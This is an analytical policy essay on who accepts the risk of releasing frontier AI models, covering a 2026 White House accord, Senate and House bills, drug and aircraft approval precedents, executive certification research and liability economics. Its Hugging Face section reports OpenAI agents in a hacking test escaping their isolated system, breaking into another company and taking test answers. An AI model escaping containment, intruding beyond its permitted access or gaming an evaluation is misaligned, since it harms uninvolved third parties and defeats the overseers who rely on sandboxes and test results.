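Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document calls for four layers of control:

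1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

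None of the four has a stated power to halt a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must ensure the company fixes problems and could reasonably demand a delay until they are fixed. But if the chief executive released the model anyway, the committee would have to rely on powers it already had under the company's own rules. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has the power to halt a release. Google and Meta have published no equivalent, so the accord may give them a new committee with no authority over a launch.

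The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on the five listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

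The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have to finish the standards to be checked. The audits have no deadline, and a company can release models while it waits for the results.

The commitments remain voluntary, though the text allows for the measures to become law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). For now, the accord adds people who can find and report problems but does not change who accepts the risk.

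### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to give the department information before deploying an advanced system. A developer that deployed one without taking part in the program would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

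The bill prohibits some deployments, but it is not a licensing law, because a company can comply by cooperating. Even if the department tested a model and found it extremely dangerous, a developer that had handed over everything requested could still release it. The department would also propose options for permanent federal oversight, so Congress might add an approval step later. A year after introducing the bill, the two senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (letter obtained by Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

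Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the accord. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate didn't vote on the bill, so the episode reveals little about how many senators support it.

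An earlier Warner bill from July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, for review at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The agency could offer security guidance after its review, but the developer would be free to ignore it.

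Three other senators, the Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were drafting a bill that would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cited Reuters. Developers would also have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

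In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would require the largest developers to undergo two independent audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including those in California, New York and Illinois.

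Unlike the state laws, the draft defines acceptable risk mitigation, and it ties that definition to a model's anticipated benefits. Under this definition, a more useful model could carry more risk. Microsoft already weighs benefits this way, but a statute would have to specify whose benefits count, since the company's profits and a patient's new medicine are both benefits of a release. In July Obernolte introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which provides for federal oversight of development and deployment.

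The most far-reaching proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Under the ban, nobody, including the new department, would have the authority to accept the risk of such a system. Officials would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, and a developer whose model fell just short could continue as before.

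### What a license would change

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested a stricter arrangement in which developers would need a license from a government regulator to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. The regulator would set safety standards with outside experts. Before deploying a model, the developer would assess its risks, let outsiders test it and show that it met the standards. The researchers also warned that licensing could slow innovation and favor large companies.

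Amodei proposed a related system in June 2026, shortly before the administration forced his company to withdraw its two models. It would require testing of advanced models by independent organizations and allow governments to block high-risk deployments. During the dispute over Fable 5, he maintained that governments should have this power but asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as Lau and colleagues reported.

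Who accepts the residual risk depends on whether the government licenses models or companies. If each model needs its own license, the regulator accepts the risk by granting it. Under a company license, like those for banks, the regulator judges whether the company is fit to make such decisions, and the chief executive goes on making them. Licensing companies takes far fewer officials, but it would not have required anyone in government to judge Astra before its release.

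| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | If the government doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in the testing program and supply what it requests | The release goes ahead |
| Warner's July 2026 bill | Give the National Security Agency access for 21 days | The release goes ahead |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Design the model with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | The release apparently goes ahead |
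| License for each model | Obtain the license | The release waits |

Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. If she had done nothing, the company could have started selling the drug. Thousands of children in other countries were born with severe defects after their mothers took thalidomide, while the United States had only a few cases. In 1962 Congress replaced this weaker default with a requirement that the FDA approve a new drug before it can be sold.

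### Should the government accept the risk?

The strongest reason for government approval is that voters can remove the people responsible. If criminals use an OpenAI model to attack a hospital, the patients and staff cannot vote out OpenAI's chief executive. A regulator also earns nothing from a release and can compare several companies' models, whereas each developer sees mainly its own.

An elected government may still judge the risk badly. In September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and his appointees would presumably have run any approval process. The events of June also had democratic defects. Trahan complained that officials were choosing who could use each model with "No law. No process. No oversight." A statute with published criteria would address most of that complaint and give companies rules they could rely on in court. But it would still have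 to let whoever was in office use their judgment about new dangers.

Congress might try to insulate the decision from presidential control by creating an independent commission. That became harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned 90 years of precedent and ruled that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The same reasoning could apply to a commission that licensed AI models.

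The government also has its own reasons to want powerful models. Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the National Security Agency reportedly kept its access to an Anthropic model during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The administration has also discussed taking a stake in OpenAI, which would let it profit from some of the releases it approved. This conflict of interest resembles the one in weapons procurement, where the department that wants an aircraft also accepts its risk.

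Expertise is a more practical difficulty. Officials who demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak were asking for something no developer can offer. But drug approval suggests that a regulator can learn enough without making the product. The manufacturer pays for the trials, and the FDA's own scientists check the data and can request more. A similar agency for AI would have to hire people who could earn much more at the companies it supervised, and hire them before the first difficult application arrived.

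Delay may be the harder problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. Anthropic had three major launches in the three months after its August 2026 Risk Report, so several generations of models would come out during a review of that length. Late approval can also lead to deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that far fewer new drugs reached the American market after the 1962 law, although other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, since the public notices the victims of a bad drug more easily than people who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if a delayed model could have helped hospitals find flaws in their software before attackers did.

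Thirty days would be more realistic than ten months, and developers have already voluntarily accepted reviews of about a month. That is enough time to run prepared tests and check a company's evidence, but probably not to investigate a kind of danger that nobody expected.

A regulator short of time and staff will be tempted to let companies review their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must by law certify each aircraft design, but it let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX design on its behalf. This included much of the work on MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House committee investigation cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this approval work reported undue pressure.

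Opponents of government approval can point out that the 737 MAX was officially certified. Supporters can reply that certification failed because the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much of its job to the manufacturer. In 2020 Congress restricted the delegation of reviews of critical design features, which suggests that it agreed with the supporters' explanation.

Delegation doesn't explain everything. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the legal authority to ground the aircraft without Boeing's permission, but it accepted the risk, warning pilots and letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. The second crash happened before the fix was ready.

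The FAA had also depended on what Boeing told it. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA officials who evaluated the aircraft. A licensing agency for frontier models would also need developers to report test results honestly, so rules against false statements, such as California's, would still matter if the government made the final decision.

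## Does signing personally change what executives do?

Most of the evidence on personal signatures comes from company accounts, audits and banking, where regulators have long wanted a named individual to vouch for something. A signature could change behavior in three ways:

- **Reminder.** Signing makes people think about honesty just when they might lie.
- **Checking.** People who know they will have to vouch for a statement examine the evidence first.
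- **Punishment.** A signature ties a person to a statement, so regulators or prosecutors can act if it is false, and the signer takes more care beforehand.

A company can add a reminder with one more line on a form. Checking takes time and access to the evidence, and punishing a false statement requires an authority that is able and willing to prove it false.

### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness before filling in a form rather than after. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their scores and travel expenses on a tax form. The researchers secretly knew the true scores. A third experiment used odometer readings from 13,488 policies at an American car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported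 driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%) than those who signed at the bottom. Drivers who report more miles usually pay more, so the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

Governments tried having people sign at the beginning of their forms instead of the end, since moving a signature line costs almost nothing. But *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported no benefit in six new studies with 5,794 participants. All five of the original researchers were among the co-authors. The most direct test repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The original experiment had found a very large effect on reported scores, about one standard deviation. In the repeat, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

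More seriously, there is strong evidence that the insurance experiment's data were fabricated. Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups' odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, and they published the data. Anonymous researchers then worked with Data Colada, a blog that checks the data behind psychology papers, and found that customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and that nobody had driven more than 50,000. Hardly anyone seemed to have rounded the new reading, although many had rounded the old one. Half the records also looked like copies of the other half with a small random number added. Data Colada wrote that nobody could tell from the file who had fabricated the data.

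The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. Its notice cited the bloggers' evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering*, an article about a later retraction. In Data Colada's *Clusterfake*, the bloggers later examined the first laboratory experiment too.

These studies mostly compared two places to sign, but a company deciding whether to require a signature needs to know whether signing is better than not signing. Two of the experiments included people who signed nothing, and those people cheated about as much as people who signed at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues considered this too little evidence to settle whether signing reduces cheating, and some other laboratory studies have found that an honesty pledge does reduce it.

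Even if a reminder to be honest worked, it would address a different problem. The participants knew their true scores and could lie about them for a few dollars. An executive who approves a dangerous model may sincerely believe that it is safe, perhaps because the launch depends on that belief. In 1986 a Morton Thiokol vice president signed the recommendation to launch Challenger after the company's managers had persuaded themselves to reject their engineers' advice. A reminder to be honest would not have helped him recognize that the seals would fail.

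### What American executives swear to

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify the company's regular financial reports.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officers certify | They have reviewed the report, know of no material falsehood in it, and have evaluated the company's internal controls | The report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances |
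| Who enforces it | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in civil cases | Federal prosecutors |
| What the government must prove | Negligence can be enough | The officer knew the report fell short |
| Maximum penalty | Civil fines and a ban from running public companies | $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer acted willfully |

FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* contains the text of the criminal penalties. Section 302 also sets out what officers must do before signing, so it is meant to make them check as well as to punish them. A chief executive who has never looked at the internal controls can't truthfully certify having evaluated them.

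### How investors reacted to the first oaths

The SEC ordered the first certifications on 27 June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It required the top two officers of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. Most had until 14 August. Researchers could therefore see whether share prices moved when an executive signed.

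Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied 688 of these companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and called certification a "non-event". Share prices didn't react noticeably when executives signed or when others missed the deadline. The companies that failed to certify were already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble. Haslem explained that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager, 2007, *FSU researcher*).

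By contrast, *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reported that share prices rose on average at companies whose executives certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) estimated gains of 0.85% to 1% at 40 banking groups. Part of the gain came on 31 July, when the first two groups certified and investors could guess that the rest would follow. The 25 next-largest groups, which the order didn't cover, gained nothing, so general good news about banking is an unlikely explanation. Hirtle suggests that outsiders learned more from an oath at banks because they find banks' accounts unusually hard to judge.

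Griffin (2003) sent the SEC a study written with David Lont that measured how far share prices moved in either direction. Among 645 companies, prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of the Act and the busiest day for certifications. Griffin thought investors were uncertain about what the new rules would cost. He and Lont also criticized the "non-event" study for including the days it was testing in its measure of a normal day, which makes an effect harder to find. But their own design can't separate the effect of the signature from that of the rest of the Act, because one of their key dates is the day Congress passed the whole law.

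Share prices are an indirect measure of executives' behavior. They show whether investors learned something from a signature, and investors learn little when an honest executive signs as expected. Corrections to the accounts would be better evidence that executives had checked them. If hundreds of executives had looked more closely that summer and found mistakes, many companies should have restated their earnings. Griffin and Lont noted that the first certifications produced no wave of restatements, although seven weeks was a short time to re-examine a large company's books.

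### Better accounts, for several possible reasons

Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies had increasingly used accounting adjustments to manage their reported profits until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002. Afterward, companies did this less and managed profits more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can cost shareholders more than accounting adjustments do, but an officer can truthfully certify the resulting figures.

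The improvement is hard to attribute to the signature because the same Act also created a regulator for auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, strengthened audit committees, protected whistleblowers and required management to report on internal controls. Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also just collapsed, which would have frightened many executives even without a new law. Ideally, a researcher would compare companies that had to certify with similar ones that did not. The June order made this possible, but only until 29 August, when the SEC extended certification to every public company. After that, nearly all of them faced the same reforms at about the same time.

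### Few executives pay for a false certificate

Regulators seldom punish executives solely for improper certification. According to Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg's *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), from 2020 to 2024 the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs for breaking the certification rule. It filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year alone. In more than 20 years, it had never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and it had apparently brought only one solely for knowing misconduct in certifying. The SEC usually added the certification claim to a fraud case, and most of the defendants ran small companies.

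The Steinbergs attribute the low count to a deliberate policy choice by the SEC, though it could also mean that executives obey the rule. The pattern of cases favors the Steinbergs' view, because it suggests that the certificate rarely lets the agency bring a case it could not have brought otherwise.

Criminal cases are harder still. One of the first big tests was the trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth. Prosecutors had plenty of evidence and several guilty pleas from the company's finance executives, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge, including false certification. Under the law, prosecutors can easily prove that a chief executive signed, but they must also prove what he knew.

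Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, found the same difficulty well beyond certification. He examined the cases that followed three large financial scandals, including the one over mortgage-backed securities. Nearly 60 criminal actions led to 13 prison sentences, although the federal system convicts almost everyone it charges. Prosecutors usually have the best evidence against junior and mid-level staff, whom juries often see as scapegoats for their bosses. It is harder to prove what more senior people knew and intended.

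The Boeing case followed this pattern. Prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Even rare punishment might deter some executives, because they have much to lose. Buell considers the deterrent effect virtually impossible to measure, since nobody knows how many corporate crimes go undetected. He puts more hope in regulation that prevents harm, though he doesn't want fewer prosecutions.

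### Two countries name their auditors

Company audits offer a cleaner test because Britain and the United States both began identifying the accounting firm partner who leads each audit, but at different times and in different forms. Readers of the audit report used to see only the firm's name.

Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the audit report personally for financial years starting from April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits before the change with those in the first year after it. Companies made fewer suspicious accounting adjustments and were less likely to only just reach a profit target. Auditors expressed formal reservations about the accounts more often, and their fees rose. Comparisons with matched American and European companies generally supported the view that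 audits had improved. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts had better information about British companies after the change, partly because of better audits.

In the United States, audit firms have had to disclose the partner's name since January 2017. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found some of the same improvements when it compared each company with itself a year earlier. It then added control groups, including companies that had already been naming their audit partner at shareholder meetings. If the new rule had caused the improvement, those companies should have improved less, but on eight of nine measures there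 was no significant difference. The study can't rule out modest effects, and like the British one it covers only the first year.

Chan Li worked on both the British study and the American one with control groups, so rivalry between researchers doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Different rules may be part of the reason. A British partner signs the report in their own name, while an American partner signs in the firm's name and the firm names the partner in a separate form, which may appear up to 35 days after the report is filed. The American regulator first considered requiring a personal signature, partly because it expected signing to have a psychological effect, but dropped the idea after the big accounting firms objected. American partners also already faced more lawsuits and stricter inspections, so there may have been less room for improvement.

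The British and American results may also differ because of how the studies were done. Britain's first signed audits came just after the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be careful anyway. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes some of that effect, but the crisis didn't hit every country equally. On balance, the British results are the best sign that a personal signature can improve checking, and the American ones suggest that publishing a name elsewhere adds little.

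### British bankers and "reasonable steps"

Britain's banking rules focus more on the jobs executives hold than on the documents they sign. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers could avoid blame because responsibility was spread so widely that nobody clearly held it. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began for banks in March 2016 and covered most of the financial industry by the end of 2019.

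A regulator must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, and their employers must confirm every year that they are fit for their jobs. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the senior manager responsible for the area where it happened for not taking the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it changed this before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't.

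The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, surveyed firms for an evaluation it published in December 2020, and about 95% reported that the rules had a positive effect on behavior. This is weak evidence, because the firms were giving their opinion of the rules to the body that enforces them. The survey also had no comparison group and couldn't show whether managers made better decisions.

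Fines on senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running its new computer system. Many customers had been unable to use their accounts after the bank moved them to that system in 2018. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million in fines.

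A separate British law comes closer to punishing someone for accepting too much risk. A senior manager who knows that a decision could cause the bank to fail, and whose conduct falls far below a reasonable standard, can go to prison for up to seven years if the bank does fail. The law has produced no well-known conviction. Prosecutors would have to show that the decision caused the failure, which is difficult when a bank collapses after years of choices by many people.

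In July 2025 the government proposed to halve the regime's burden. The Treasury wanted to take the certification part out of legislation so that regulators could replace it with something lighter. It also wanted fewer appointments to need approval in advance. The regulators began consulting on simpler procedures at the same time. These proposals mainly concerned paperwork and hiring delays, and kept the principle of individual responsibility.

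### Answering for the process or the outcome

The British rules judge managers mainly on what they did to prevent a problem. Psychologists have compared this with judging people on outcomes. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose a product to invest in, told them it had done badly, and asked how much more money to spend on it. Students who expected to explain how they decided put less money into the failing product than students who expected to answer for the results.

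A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify their decision to an audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this afterwards tend to defend what they have already decided. An executive who first sees the certificate the day before a launch, after months of promising the product to customers, is in the second group.

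Welton Chang, Tetlock and others later randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable only for their methods, and the gap grew over time, which is a reason not to ignore outcomes. Accountability for methods made people better at sharing what they knew. But the forecasters learned within months whether they had been right, and could improve. A manager guarding against a rare disaster may go a whole career without learning whether good precautions or luck prevented it.

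### Side effects of personal liability

An executive who must sign for the work of thousands of people will usually ask some of them to sign first. After 2002, many American companies had their division heads and accountants sign internal certificates for the chief executive to rely on. This can improve checking, because the accountant at a factory knows its stock better than headquarters does, but it can also let everyone rely on somebody else to do the checking.

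Suppose a tester at an AI company writes that the safeguards blocked every attack the team had time to try. The head of testing certifies that the safeguards passed, the head of safety certifies that the model meets the company's framework, and the chief executive signs that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tester's remark about time never reaches the chief executive, even though nobody has lied. Something similar happened at TSB, which had written assurances from its supplier that the new system was ready but did too little to check the basis for them.

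Fear of an investigation also affects what people write down. A British manager has good reason to keep a file of warnings, questions and meetings in case a regulator later asks whether they took reasonable steps. The manager will uncover real problems by asking some of those questions, but will ask others only to have them on file. The same fear can keep useful doubts out of the record, because a memo about a weakness becomes evidence against anyone who signed despite it.

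Excess caution is harder to recognize. The accounting firm PwC warned in 2009, in a letter quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that worries about personal liability could make partners "less willing to make professional judgments". The big firms had an interest in saying so, but the British results don't rule this out, because auditors who express more reservations may be finding more problems or protecting themselves. In AI development, where competition pushes companies towards early release, a more cautious signer might be an improvement. But that signer could also hold back a security fix because approving any change carries a personal risk.

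Companies can adapt to personal signing by choosing who signs for which work. In *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, Deng, Kim and Ye built a mathematical model in which publicly naming audit partners helps rival employers spot talented ones. An accounting firm may respond by assigning partners to less suitable clients to make their success less visible, even though this lowers audit quality. The model shows that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

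Companies can also adapt more crudely, by having someone sign who can't change the decision. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a 1984 book, and some told him that their companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". This person took the blame if something went wrong and could expect a safer job after a few years of good service. An AI company could do much the same by having its head of safety certify a launch that only the chief executive can delay.

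### What an officer could certify about a frontier model

A finance chief certifies accounts against detailed accounting rules, and an auditor can later show that a figure was wrong. Nobody has written equivalent rules for how much risk a frontier model may pose. An officer who certifies that the risk is acceptable is therefore giving an opinion, which is very hard to prove false unless the officer plainly didn't believe it. California's SB 1047 would have partly shared this weakness, because its signed statement included an assessment of possible harm. Narrower statements would be easier to check.

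| What the officer signs | How someone could show it was false |
|---|---|
| Staff completed every test that the safety framework requires | Compare the test records with the framework |
| I read the full results and the advisers' written objections | Check what the officer received and when |
| This list includes every serious weakness known to our testers | Ask the testers |
| The safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Only if someone has defined "sufficiently" beforehand |
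| The remaining risk is acceptable | Only by showing that the officer didn't believe it |

The first three statements would make the officer check something, and an auditor could test them within weeks. But an officer could complete every test, read every objection and still accept far too much risk, just as an American executive can truthfully certify profits that came from cutting research. The last statement is still worth signing because it identifies the person who made the decision. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra did not identify that person.

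Punishment after the event is a weak deterrent against unlikely catastrophes. Suppose an officer thinks a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and would certainly serve 20 years in prison if it did. Multiplying the sentence by the probability gives less than a day. An officer who cares only about the penalty would give that little weight against the profit from the launch. In the worst cases, the company, the courts or the officer might not survive long enough to complete a trial. Officers also care about other people's lives, but that restraint doesn't come from the penalty.

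An officer can face a penalty for a false statement about testing even without a disaster. If an auditor has a one in three chance of discovering that staff skipped a required test, even a ban from the industry would deter the officer more than a remote chance of prison. Investigators could also check signed statements after smaller incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, an investigator could have compared a signed list of known weaknesses with what staff had written before the test.

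The psychological research suggests asking for the signature early. An officer who learns at the start of testing which statements they will have to sign can still order more tests. If the statements first arrive with the launch announcement, the officer will mostly have reasons to agree.

The signer also needs the power to delay the release. Anthropic's policy already gives two officers that responsibility, so each could sign separately and record any disagreement. If the officers relied on certificates from their staff, they could also receive the testers' original reports, with the limits of each test left in.

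## People who bear the risk without deciding

Releasing a model can harm people who never heard of the decision, while the officer who signed for the release may never be harmed. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym on an isolated system to measure how well its models could hack. It left off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see the most the models could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

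The intruders reached some internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's service credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. When it published this account on 16 July, it still didn't know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own.

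OpenAI had a good reason to run the test, since a developer needs to know what its models can do to choose the right safeguards. But OpenAI alone judged that the isolation was strong enough, and Hugging Face had no chance to refuse, prepare or ask for payment. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in, so the danger to outsiders came partly from its choice to test without them.

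Afterwards OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security staff access to models for defensive work. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also asked for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Delangue did not sue.

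Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, arguing that responding to the Hugging Face hack had diverted the group's work and resources. It called OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice and asked the court to prohibit such conduct in future (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A recent California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

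### When a release pays for the company but not for society

OpenAI could afford $100 million. A catastrophe could cost more than everything a developer owns, and this changes the developer's incentives.

Suppose a company gains B from releasing a model, and the release has a probability p of causing harm H. The company has assets A, which is the most it can lose. It therefore expects to pay p × min(H, A), where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. A company that cares only about money releases the model if

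B > p × min(H, A).

Society has to count the whole harm, and also the benefits to everyone else, W. For society, the release is worthwhile if

B + W > p × H.

A model can meet either condition without meeting the other. The table compares two hypothetical models that carry the same risk. One writes advertisements, and the other helps hospitals diagnose rare diseases.

| | Advertising model | Hospital model |
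|---|---|---|
| Company's gain, B | $2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Benefits to others, W | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| Probability of catastrophe, p | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm, H | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Company's assets, A | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Company's expected payment | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Society's expected harm | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| What the company does | Releases it | Holds it back |
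| What a release does for society | Loses $5 billion | Gains $10.3 billion |

The company releases the advertising model because it ignores 95% of the expected harm. It holds back the hospital model because most of the benefit goes to patients who never pay the company. Making the company pay for the full harm would correct the first decision but not the second, since its expected payments for the hospital model would rise from $0.5 billion to $10 billion. To get that model released, a government would have to pay for some of the public benefit or take on some of the liability.

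The formula overstates the value of some releases. If the advertising model's $2 billion in profit came entirely from a rival's customers, the company would gain what the rival lost, and society would be no better off.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed what happens when someone who causes harm can't pay for all of it. Its example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Such a company will take up dangerous activities too readily and spend too little on safety once it has started.

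The shortfall in safety spending can be large. A company stops spending on safeguards when another dollar would reduce its own expected payments by less than a dollar. In the example above, the possible harm is 20 times the company's assets, so the last dollar it spends on making a catastrophe less likely prevents $20 of expected harm. Society would want it to keep spending well beyond that point.

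Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that the effect of being unable to pay full damages depends on whether a company can reduce the probability of an accident, its size or both. In the example, halving the probability is worth $5 billion to society and $250 million to the company. Reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion is worth $9 billion to society and nothing to the company, which would lose everything in either case. A developer that responded only to liability would therefore have especially little reason to pay for measures that contain a disaster, such as a fast way to shut a model down everywhere.

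Victims also have to prove who harmed them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat this as a separate problem, because it reduces liability by a proportion instead of capping it. If victims could identify the responsible developer in only one catastrophe out of four, its expected payment would fall from $500 million to $125 million. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions but could not tell which model had taken them until OpenAI came forward.

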